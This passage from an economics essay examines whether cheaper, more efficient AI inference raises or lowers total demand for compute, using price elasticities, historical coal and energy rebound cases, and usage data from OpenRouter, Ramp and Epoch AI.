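The same elasticity can produce very different rebounds, depending on the size of the saving. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold saving has a rebound of 24%, but a 10% improvement in efficiency has one of 49%. Most energy studies cover small improvements, so their rebound percentages don't apply directly to a technology whose costs fall severalfold a year, and it is safer to compare elasticities.

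The elasticity may also change over time. If it is 1.5 during one tenfold saving per task and 0.5 during the next, total compute first rises 3.2-fold and then returns to its original level, while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold over both periods. Someone who measured only the first period would forecast that total compute would triple again.

### When compute is only part of the price

Buyers rarely pay for compute alone. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI might change companies, gives the cost of letting an AI agent do a task as:

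cost of a task = cost of compute + expected cost of mistakes

Suppose a company uses an agent to check contracts. Each check uses $0.10 of compute, and one check in a thousand contains a mistake that costs the company $100. Mistakes therefore add an expected $0.10 per check, for a total of $0.20. If software makes the compute ten times cheaper, the total falls by 45%, to $0.11.

At an elasticity of 1.5, that makes the company check about 2.5 times as many contracts. Each check uses a tenth of the compute, so total compute falls to about a quarter of its old level. The same elasticity more than tripled total compute when compute was the only cost. If s is compute's share of the original price, the rule becomes:

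total compute changes by a factor of (1 ÷ g) × (1 − s + s ÷ g)^(−ε)

If compute makes up half the price of a task (s = 50%), even free compute would only halve the price. The price elasticity of demand would have to be about 3.9 for a tenfold saving in compute per task to leave total compute unchanged. If s is 90%, an elasticity of 1.5 is enough for the same saving to raise total compute, but only by about 20%.

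Sellers can also limit the growth in demand by keeping some of the saving as profit. If compute per task falls tenfold but the price falls only threefold, an elasticity of 1.5 gives 5.2 times as many tasks and about half as much total compute. Sellers may often do this with models already on the market. In Zhu's price index, described earlier, the price of a model that stayed on sale fell only about 7% a year.

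People who use a free chatbot pay nothing, so how their use changes depends on what the company does with the saving. It might raise the daily message limit, switch everyone to a larger model or lose less money. Speed can matter as much as price. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), on the use of AI to evaluate work in organisations, expects total use to grow only if cost and waiting time fall a lot, many useful evaluations are currently too expensive, and other costs don't dominate. It presents this as a hypothesis to test and warns against treating the Jevons analogy as a law.

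### What happened with coal and other energy

William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, set out the paradox in his 1865 book *The Coal Question*. At a time when many people in Britain feared running out of coal, he argued that better engines would increase consumption, although some experts hoped they would make the coal last longer. James Watt's steam engine needed much less coal than Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine to do the same work, yet Britain's coal consumption soared after Watt introduced it. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes Jevons as writing that, as a rule, "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

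The explanation is plausible for coal because fuel was a large part of the cost of steam power, and many industries could use an engine once it became cheap enough to run. But Britain was also industrialising rapidly, so the rise in consumption doesn't show how much coal the country would have burned had it kept Newcomen's engines.

Modern energy studies mostly find a rebound well below 100%. A 2000 survey by the economists Greening, Greene and Difiglio put it at 10–30% for home heating and driving. People with a more efficient car drive somewhat more, but fuel is only part of the cost of a trip, and they have a limited number of places to go. Epoch AI makes the same point about fuel economy, but notes that using water more efficiently has often increased total consumption.

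For small improvements, a rebound of 20% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.2. If demand for AI responded that weakly, a tenfold saving per task would cut total compute to about a sixth of its old level.

These studies measure only the direct response to a cheaper service, not the effect on the wider economy. Cheaper energy makes people richer, and they spend some of the extra income on other things that use energy. In 1992 the economist Harry Saunders showed that in standard models of economic growth, greater energy efficiency can raise total energy use. Economists still dispute how often that happens in practice. Demand for compute could rise in the same way if AI makes the economy grow faster, even if people don't respond much to the price of AI itself.

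A huge saving can lead to very little extra use, as it did with food. Over the twentieth century, American farms became far more productive and food became cheaper, but people didn't eat many times more of it. Farming's share of American workers fell from 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today.

### Can AI avoid saturation?

Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI argues that energy is a poor guide to AI, and that more efficient algorithms will probably increase spending on compute. The argument depends on how easily AI can replace other things people pay for, such as human labour. Economists call AI a "gross substitute" for other goods if a fall in its price raises the share of money that people spend on it. In the simplest model, with σ for the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else, a g-fold fall in AI's price has this effect:

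spending on AI ÷ spending on other goods changes by a factor of g^(σ − 1)

This has the same form as the rule for total compute, and σ is almost equal to ε while AI is a small part of the economy. If σ is 1.5 and the price of AI falls to a tenth of its previous level, spending on AI relative to other goods becomes about 3.2 times as large.

"Gross substitute" describes how AI relates to other goods, not how software relates to chips. If AI is a gross substitute for labour, more efficient software complements chips, meaning it raises demand for them.

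Barnett's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms became much more efficient. This shows that efficiency does not necessarily reduce spending. It is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the rise, because AI also became more capable and more popular, and companies might have bought even more chips if each task had needed more compute. Barnett attributes the rise to both cheaper AI services and the performance effect, in which better methods make large training runs more worthwhile.

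The essay also includes the best historical case against its conclusion. Between 1945 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000. After the dot-com crash, spending stopped keeping pace with the economy, and by early 2025 it was about 0.6% of GDP, even though computation kept getting cheaper.

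Barnett suggests the market had become saturated. A first mobile phone is very useful, but a second adds little because a person can use only one at a time. If everyone already has a good chatbot for routine questions, halving the compute per answer will nearly halve the total compute used to answer them.

Computing's share of GDP fell even as people bought more operations, because chips got cheaper. More efficient software, by contrast, doesn't change the price of a chip. If software improves and spending on chips falls while their price stays the same, people are buying fewer chips.

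Replacing workers could delay saturation, because each fall in price makes AI competitive for more tasks. Suppose people charge $8 each for 1,000 difficult tasks, $4 each for 3,000 ordinary ones and $2 each for 5,000 easy ones. AI can do all of them equally well at the same compute cost per task, and companies use it whenever it is cheaper than a person. The table shows what happens as better software repeatedly halves the compute cost.

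| AI's cost per task | Tasks done by AI | Total spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | $0 |
| $5 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| $2.50 | 4,000 | $10,000 |
| $1.25 | 9,000 | $11,250 |
| $0.625 | 9,000 | $5,625 |

With chip prices unchanged, spending is proportional to the number of chips. The first three halvings increase spending, but the fourth cuts it in half because AI already does all the tasks. To keep spending rising, companies would have to find new work that was previously too expensive for anyone to do.

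Barnett expects AI to take on enough new work to outweigh the saving per task, first through agents that can do remote jobs and eventually through systems that can do any job. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, so if companies spent as much on compute as they now spend on wages, spending on computing hardware would rise about a hundredfold.

The hundredfold figure seems to be stated too confidently. Today's wage is the most a company would pay to replace a worker with AI that does the same work, and competition could push the price far below that. If AI did everyone's current work for a hundredth of their wages, it would cost about 0.6% of GDP, roughly what the US already spends on computing hardware. Spending could approach the current wage bill if chips were so scarce that companies bid up their price, or if people bought about a hundred times as much work at the lower price. In the first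 case, much of the extra money would go to chip sellers as profit, and the number of chips would not grow a hundredfold.

### When cheap AI changes how people build software

The calculations so far assume that a task always needs the same number of tokens, but developers can respond to a lower price by using more. In the contract example, suppose that running each check five times and comparing the results halves the risk of a mistake. At the original price, this would raise the total cost, including expected mistakes, from $0.20 to $0.55, so the company wouldn't do it. After the tenfold saving, five runs cost $0.05 and expected mistakes cost another $0.05. The total of $0.10 is less than the $0.11 for a single run, so the company switches to five. Each run needs a tenth as much compute as before, but compute per contract falls only by half.

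Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a theory around this response, which they call a structural Jevons paradox. In their model, companies choose how complex to make their AI agents. A more complex agent might take more reasoning steps, call more tools or keep more text in its memory. With d for complexity, the main equations are:

gain in the model's effectiveness = 1 + φ × d^ν, with ν between 0 and 1

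tokens per unit of output = 1 + ξ × d

Here φ sets how much complexity helps, and ξ sets how many tokens it takes. Because ν is below 1, each extra step of complexity helps less than the one before but uses the same number of tokens. A company adds complexity until another step would cost more than it is worth. When tokens get cheaper, it adds more complexity.

The total elasticity is the percentage rise in companies' output plus the percentage rise in tokens used per unit of output when the token price falls by 1%. Spending on tokens rises if the sum is above 1. If output rises by 0.5%, tokens per unit must rise by more than 0.5% for spending to rise. If complexity accounts for half the tokens, companies would have to raise complexity by more than 1%. Zhang and Zhang's proof therefore holds only if companies redesign their software enough, and whether they do is in dispute.

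The choice of equations makes a strong response to lower token prices likely. In the model, the gain from complexity has no upper limit, so when tokens are very cheap, a company spends a roughly constant share of its selling price on them. Halving the token price then doubles the tokens used per unit of output. That is already an elasticity of 1, so any growth in output increases total spending on tokens.

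An agent that already gets nearly every contract right has little room to improve. Suppose the gain approaches a ceiling, and doubling the complexity halves the remaining distance to it. With this one change to the model, halving the price of very cheap tokens multiplies tokens per unit by only about 1.4. A company that sells the same amount as before would then spend about 29% less on tokens.

The equations also hold a company's selling price fixed, however much it and its competitors produce. In a real market, a large supply of cheap contract checks would lower the price of a check and make further expansion less attractive. This is the saturation problem again, which the model leaves out of companies' design choices.

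Zhang and Zhang report an elasticity of 1.42. At that value, cutting the compute per task tenfold would raise total compute about 2.6-fold if compute made up the whole price. They estimated the elasticity by halving the token price in a simulation, so the figure follows from their assumptions and can't confirm them.

A later version of the paper uses real data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. Zhang and Zhang estimated how the number of tokens per request responds to price. Their estimates ranged from −0.12 to 0.19 depending on the method, so they couldn't tell whether lower prices made requests longer or shorter. They set the response to zero in the rest of their calculations, which removes the mechanism behind the structural Jevons paradox.

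Developers seem to be building more demanding agents. The later version reports that tokens per request among coding agents rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October 2026, while the price of a given quality fell. Cheaper tokens may explain the rise, but so may newer models' ability to handle longer tasks, which would make long requests worthwhile even at the old price.

Prompt caching can let a server skip most of the work of processing a coding agent's input, so a request with nearly three times as many tokens does not need nearly three times as much compute.

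## Has cheaper AI raised or lowered the total demand for compute?

The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, while AI has become much cheaper. Nobody has shown how much of the growth the lower prices caused. The best short-run estimates suggest that when one seller cuts its price by 1%, use of its service rises by about 1%, partly because customers switch from other sellers. Total use must rise by less than that, so over a few weeks cheaper AI probably saves some compute. Over several years, total use could respond much more.

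### Tokens, spending and chip time

Most data on AI usage is measured in tokens, because AI companies charge by the token, but some tokens take far more compute than others. Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model, uses 32 billion weights per token, four times as many as the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier examples. A developer who switches from Kimi to the smaller model and processes twice as many tokens would need half as many operations.

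Longer requests also use more chip time per token. Epoch AI estimated that all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second if they ran only Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate 500 million, one-fortieth as many. Even counting input tokens, the chips process only about a third as many tokens per second when requests are long.

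*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago. If Google's computing capacity grew at the same rate as the world's, it grew about 11-fold in that time. Smaller models, cached input and better software could all help explain the difference.

Spending is a better guide to compute, once one allows for sellers' profits and the price of renting chips:

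chip-hours = spending × (1 − seller's margin) ÷ rent per chip-hour

Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, gives figures for businesses that use Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and tracks spending. Their token use rose 11.1-fold and their spending on tokens 4.7-fold. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, also reports that chip rents rose 48% over the past year. If the token figures cover about a year too, and margins didn't change, these businesses used about 3.2 times as many chip-hours as before. If sellers' margins rose from 40% to 50%, they used only about 2.6 times as many. Either way, chip time grew far less than the token count. (Chip-hours aren't a perfect measure either, since an hour on a newer chip gets more done.)

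### Different prices for the same model

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, made the most careful estimate of how buyers respond to price. They used data from the OpenRouter marketplace. Simply comparing the use of cheap and expensive models would be misleading, because good models tend to be both expensive and popular. But several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so Demirer and colleagues compared those companies with one another:

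log(daily tokens) = b × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum text length + fixed effects

The fixed effects control for whatever makes a model popular on a particular day, and whatever makes one host of that model consistently more popular than another. This leaves mostly the effect of hosts changing their prices. The elasticity is b without its minus sign.

The estimated elasticity from 32,539 daily observations is 0.55 without allowing for differences between models, 1.08 after allowing for them, and 1.11 with the full set of fixed effects. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. A saving per task raises total compute only if the elasticity is above 1, and the interval includes values on both sides of 1.

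The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because these figures include customers who switch from one host to another. Suppose ten companies host a model and have equal shares of its use. One cuts its price by 10% and serves 12% more tokens, but ten of those twelve percentage points come from customers of the other nine. The average price across all ten falls by about 1% and total use rises by 0.2%, so the overall elasticity is only about 0.2. The ten points for switching are made up for this example, and nobody knows the real number.

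Software also makes some of these choices. When a customer doesn't pick a host, OpenRouter automatically chooses one, based partly on price. A price cut can therefore bring a host more work without anyone deciding to use more AI.

Demirer and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run, but don't rule one out over longer periods. A company might take a year to build a product around a cheaper model, and an estimate based on daily price changes would miss that. The estimate also covers only open models, because closed models cost nearly the same everywhere. Closed models handled about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

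They also found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Two fast, cheap models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, seemed to add use without reducing use of the leading models. This is some evidence that cheap AI creates new demand, but Grok Code Fast 1 was free in a popular coding app, and some of its users may have come from outside OpenRouter.

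### OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026

A larger price change came on 27 July 2026, when OpenRouter began selling two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, at half price. Three days later OpenAI cut its own list prices, so buyers on OpenRouter paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna until the promotion ended on 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, which OpenAI launched on the same day as the other two but which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold.

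If price explained all of the growth, the elasticity would be about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Both are above 1, but they only measure demand for single products. When a supermarket halves the price of one brand of pasta, it sells a lot more of that brand mainly because customers switch from other brands, not because they eat much more pasta.

OpenRouter reports that about three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. But shares must add up to 100%, so other models' share can fall even if no customers switch. Suppose OpenRouter handles 1,000 tokens, of which Terra and Luna account for 7. If those 7 become 84 and the other 993 stay the same, Terra and Luna's share rises from 0.7% to 7.8%, exactly the rise that OpenRouter reports. Use of most other companies' models rose a little during the promotion, though use of Anthropic's didn't. It might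 have risen faster without the discounts, but we can't tell from shares alone.

Customers could also have come from outside OpenRouter. The half-price offer applied only there, so a developer who normally bought directly from OpenAI had a good reason to switch. All of that developer's tokens would appear as new in OpenRouter's figures.

The change in use after the promotion is harder to explain by price. The price of both models doubled when the offer ended, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer. Only about 32% of the customers who had tried the models were still using them. In a later post, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Evidently, a handful of companies launching products can affect these figures as much as a large price change.

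OpenAI did link Luna's lower price to better software. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of using Sol to find calculations that its chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip, and to spread work more evenly among its machines. If these changes had cut the compute per token by 80%, as much as the list price fell, 13.8 times as many tokens would need about 2.8 times as much compute. If they had cut it by only half, with OpenAI accepting a lower profit to cover the rest of the price cut, the same number of tokens would need 6.9 times as much. Part of any increase in compute would then be due to lower profits rather than better software.

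### Spending on OpenRouter and Ramp

OpenRouter's figures for most of 2026 show use growing much faster than spending. The table also includes Ramp's figures, taken from Tunguz, for a longer period.

| Data | Period | Tokens | Spending | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | January to November 2026 | 44 times as many | 7.6 times as much | down 83% |
| OpenRouter | latest four weeks compared with the previous four | up 39% | unchanged | down about 28% |
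| Ramp | January 2025 to November 2026 | 85 times as many | 29 times as much | down 54% |

The OpenRouter figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), except for the 28%, which is calculated from the other two numbers in that row. Ramp's numbers are slightly inconsistent, because if spending rose 29-fold and tokens 85-fold, the average price should have fallen by about 66%.

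OpenRouter also publishes its own measure of elasticity, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. The first figure can't be a real response to price, because it would mean that halving the price raises use 45-fold. More likely, use was growing quickly for other reasons while prices changed little. YipitData's *AI & Software* found that the average price on OpenRouter fell only about 15% in the first three months of the year, so most of the 83% drop came later.

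Any elasticity calculated by attributing all growth to price has this problem. Suppose use grows 30% because new customers arrive, while the price falls 5%. Dividing 30 by 5 gives an elasticity of 6, even if no customer noticed the lower price. Tunguz calculates elasticities of 4.3 for Ramp and 6.8 for OpenRouter in much the same way, so those figures are probably also far too high.

*Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) exaggerates the fall to 1.2, describing the elasticity as getting ever closer to zero. At zero, spending would fall as fast as prices, but spending on OpenRouter has only levelled off, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.

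In the latest four weeks, OpenRouter customers used 39% more tokens but spent the same amount. Unless sellers' margins or chip rental prices fell, the extra tokens took no extra chip time. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and EconoTimes notes that the figures leave out subscriptions, free models and purchases made directly from AI companies.

Average prices can also fall without any seller cutting a price. Tunguz points out that cached tokens cost up to 90% less than others. Suppose ordinary input costs $1 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.10. If the cached share rises from 50% to 80%, the average price falls from $0.55 to $0.28 per million tokens, and the server also does much less work per token.

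Switching to smaller models has a similar effect. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the average price paid by Ramp's customers fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes this partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Some employers had begun setting a cheaper model as the default for their staff.

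In August 2026, the heaviest users, the top 1% of Ramp's customers, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10%, to about $7,200 a month. Roytburg reports that this group accounts for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. If spending fell because cheaper models did the same work, efficiency was reducing the compute these companies needed. But this is only one month of data, and spending may have fallen because August is a holiday month.

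Anthropic's accounts suggest the opposite. According to Tunguz, its revenue rose 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which Ramp's card data miss. Tunguz also notes that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after it released Claude Opus 4.5, which cost less per task, in November 2025. He infers that demand is very sensitive to price. But Opus 4.5 was also a new model, and customers may have wanted it for what it could do.

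### Chips, investment and electricity

The OpenRouter and Ramp figures exclude training and cover only a small part of inference. The best evidence for total demand is how many chips companies buy. Epoch AI estimates this from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage, then converts each kind of chip into an equivalent number of H100s because chips differ so much in computing power. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips are faster.

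| Measure | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold a year | since 2022 |
| New capacity sold each quarter | about 6-fold a year | 2023 |
| New capacity sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | since 2024 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | one year, reported in November 2026 |
| Arithmetic capacity over the same year | 2.6-fold | one year, reported in November 2026 |
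| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold a year | reported in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold a year | reported in November 2026 |

Sales of new capacity are still growing quickly, though much more slowly than in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

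Each unit of computing power that companies bought could do about 1.8 times as much work running agents as a year earlier. Companies could have done the same amount of work with fewer chips, but they bought more chips.

Spending has grown too. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that by February 2026 the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Dubach puts AI capital spending at $560 billion. Some of this money pays for buildings, power equipment and chipmakers' profits, so spending is not a direct measure of computing power.

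All the AI chips sold by January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a more recent figure of tens of gigawatts, although one chatbot question uses less energy than running a microwave for 10 seconds.

Chip rents have risen along with sales, so demand must have grown faster than supply. The 48% rise in rents that Tunguz reports comes from data on Nvidia's Hopper and Ampere chips, which include the H100 and the even older A100. If better software had created a surplus of chips, owners of these old chips would have struggled to rent them out. Instead, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 30–50% when customers renewed their leases.

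The shortage also limits how much efficiency can change total compute in the short run. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as describing cloud GPUs as sold out. When every available chip is in use, the total depends on how many chips the factories can make. If one company's software frees a thousand chips, another company rents them, and the world's compute stays the same. Better software then allows more answers and keeps rents lower than they would otherwise have been. It changes the number of chips only later, when companies decide how many to order.

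### Did lower prices cause the growth?

Chip sales and efficiency both rose, which is consistent with efficiency having raised total compute, lowered it or made no difference. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI reports, and the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year, as estimated earlier, then the amount of AI work at constant quality grew about tenfold a year. The table shows how much of that growth would have happened if AI prices had not changed, under different elasticities. The simplifying assumptions are that compute is the only cost of AI, sellers pass on all savings and chip prices stay the same.

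| Elasticity | Growth in AI work at unchanged prices | Effect of one year's efficiency gain on total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7-fold | 42% less |
| 1 | 3.3-fold | none |
| 1.5 | 1.9-fold | 73% more |

All three rows give the same observed growth in capacity. Choosing between them requires knowing how fast demand would have grown if AI had never become cheaper. If it would have grown more than 3.3-fold a year, efficiency has reduced the number of chips needed.

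Demand could have grown that fast without lower prices for several reasons, most obviously because models became more useful. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter was fairly stable in 2025, at about $1 per million for input and $2 to $4 for output, although the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Most customers evidently paid about the same per token for a better model rather than taking the whole saving as a lower bill.

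Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. It also found that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year on average, or about 19% a month. At that rate, falling prices alone would explain the monthly doubling only if the price elasticity of demand were above 3. It's more likely that the agents became good enough to trust with more work.

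Efficiency is still partly responsible for the growth in demand, because better algorithms helped make models more useful. Treating all demand for better models as unrelated to efficiency therefore underestimates efficiency's effect on demand. The effect of faster inference code is easier to separate because the code leaves the model unchanged, but it accounts for only part of the fall in price.

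New users also raise demand without any change in price. Epoch AI notes that the big companies have mostly kept their subscriptions at the same price, such as $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Someone who signs up at $20 hasn't responded to a price cut, though cheaper inference may have improved what the subscription includes.

Some low prices don't reflect any saving in compute. Companies have given away Grok Code Fast 1, sold Terra and Luna at a discount, and offered new models at temporary prices. Willison reports that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026. If customers use more of a model because its owner is selling it cheaply to win market share, the resulting rise in total compute isn't caused by efficient software.

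Companies also buy chips for customers they don't have yet. Roytburg notes that firms like CoreWeave finance data centres before they have tenants. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Such spending depends on what executives expect demand to be in several years. They may expect cheaper AI to create that demand, as Satya Nadella did in January 2025, but the spending doesn't show that they are right. Rising rents suggest that customers have wanted the chips so far.

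Efficiency also appears to have allowed use to grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all companies together, had been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a fixed model grew 3.4-fold. Epoch AI suggests that smaller, more efficient models made this possible. It is unclear whether, without those models, customers would have paid for more chips or gone without the extra tokens.

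### What a better test would need

A good test would change the price of AI independently of a model's quality or popularity. Demirer and colleagues write that the ideal way to measure switching between models would be to give randomly chosen users access to a new one, but they had no such experiment. An AI company could run a similar experiment on prices. Suppose new kernels halve the chip time per answer, and the company doubles the message limit for a random half of its subscribers. If that group sends 60% more messages than the others, its members use 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times as much compute as they did with the old kernels. Their compute use falls by 20%, compared with 50% if they had sent the same number of messages.

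The company would also have to find out what those subscribers did elsewhere. If they sent more messages because they had cancelled a rival's chatbot, the total saving would be larger than 20%. The experiment might have to run for a year or more to give people time to change their habits and business customers time to build new products. The company would need to record chip time, not just tokens, because a subscriber might start sending longer documents or choose a larger model.

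Even a perfect experiment at one company would not show what happens to the chips that more efficient software frees. Other companies may rent them, and some may train larger models because rents have fallen. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare chip orders after an unexpected software improvement with what buyers had planned before it. DeepSeek's releases around the start of 2025 came close to being such an improvement. But buyers rarely publish their plans in enough detail, and by the time newly ordered chips are running in data centres, several more generations of models have come out.
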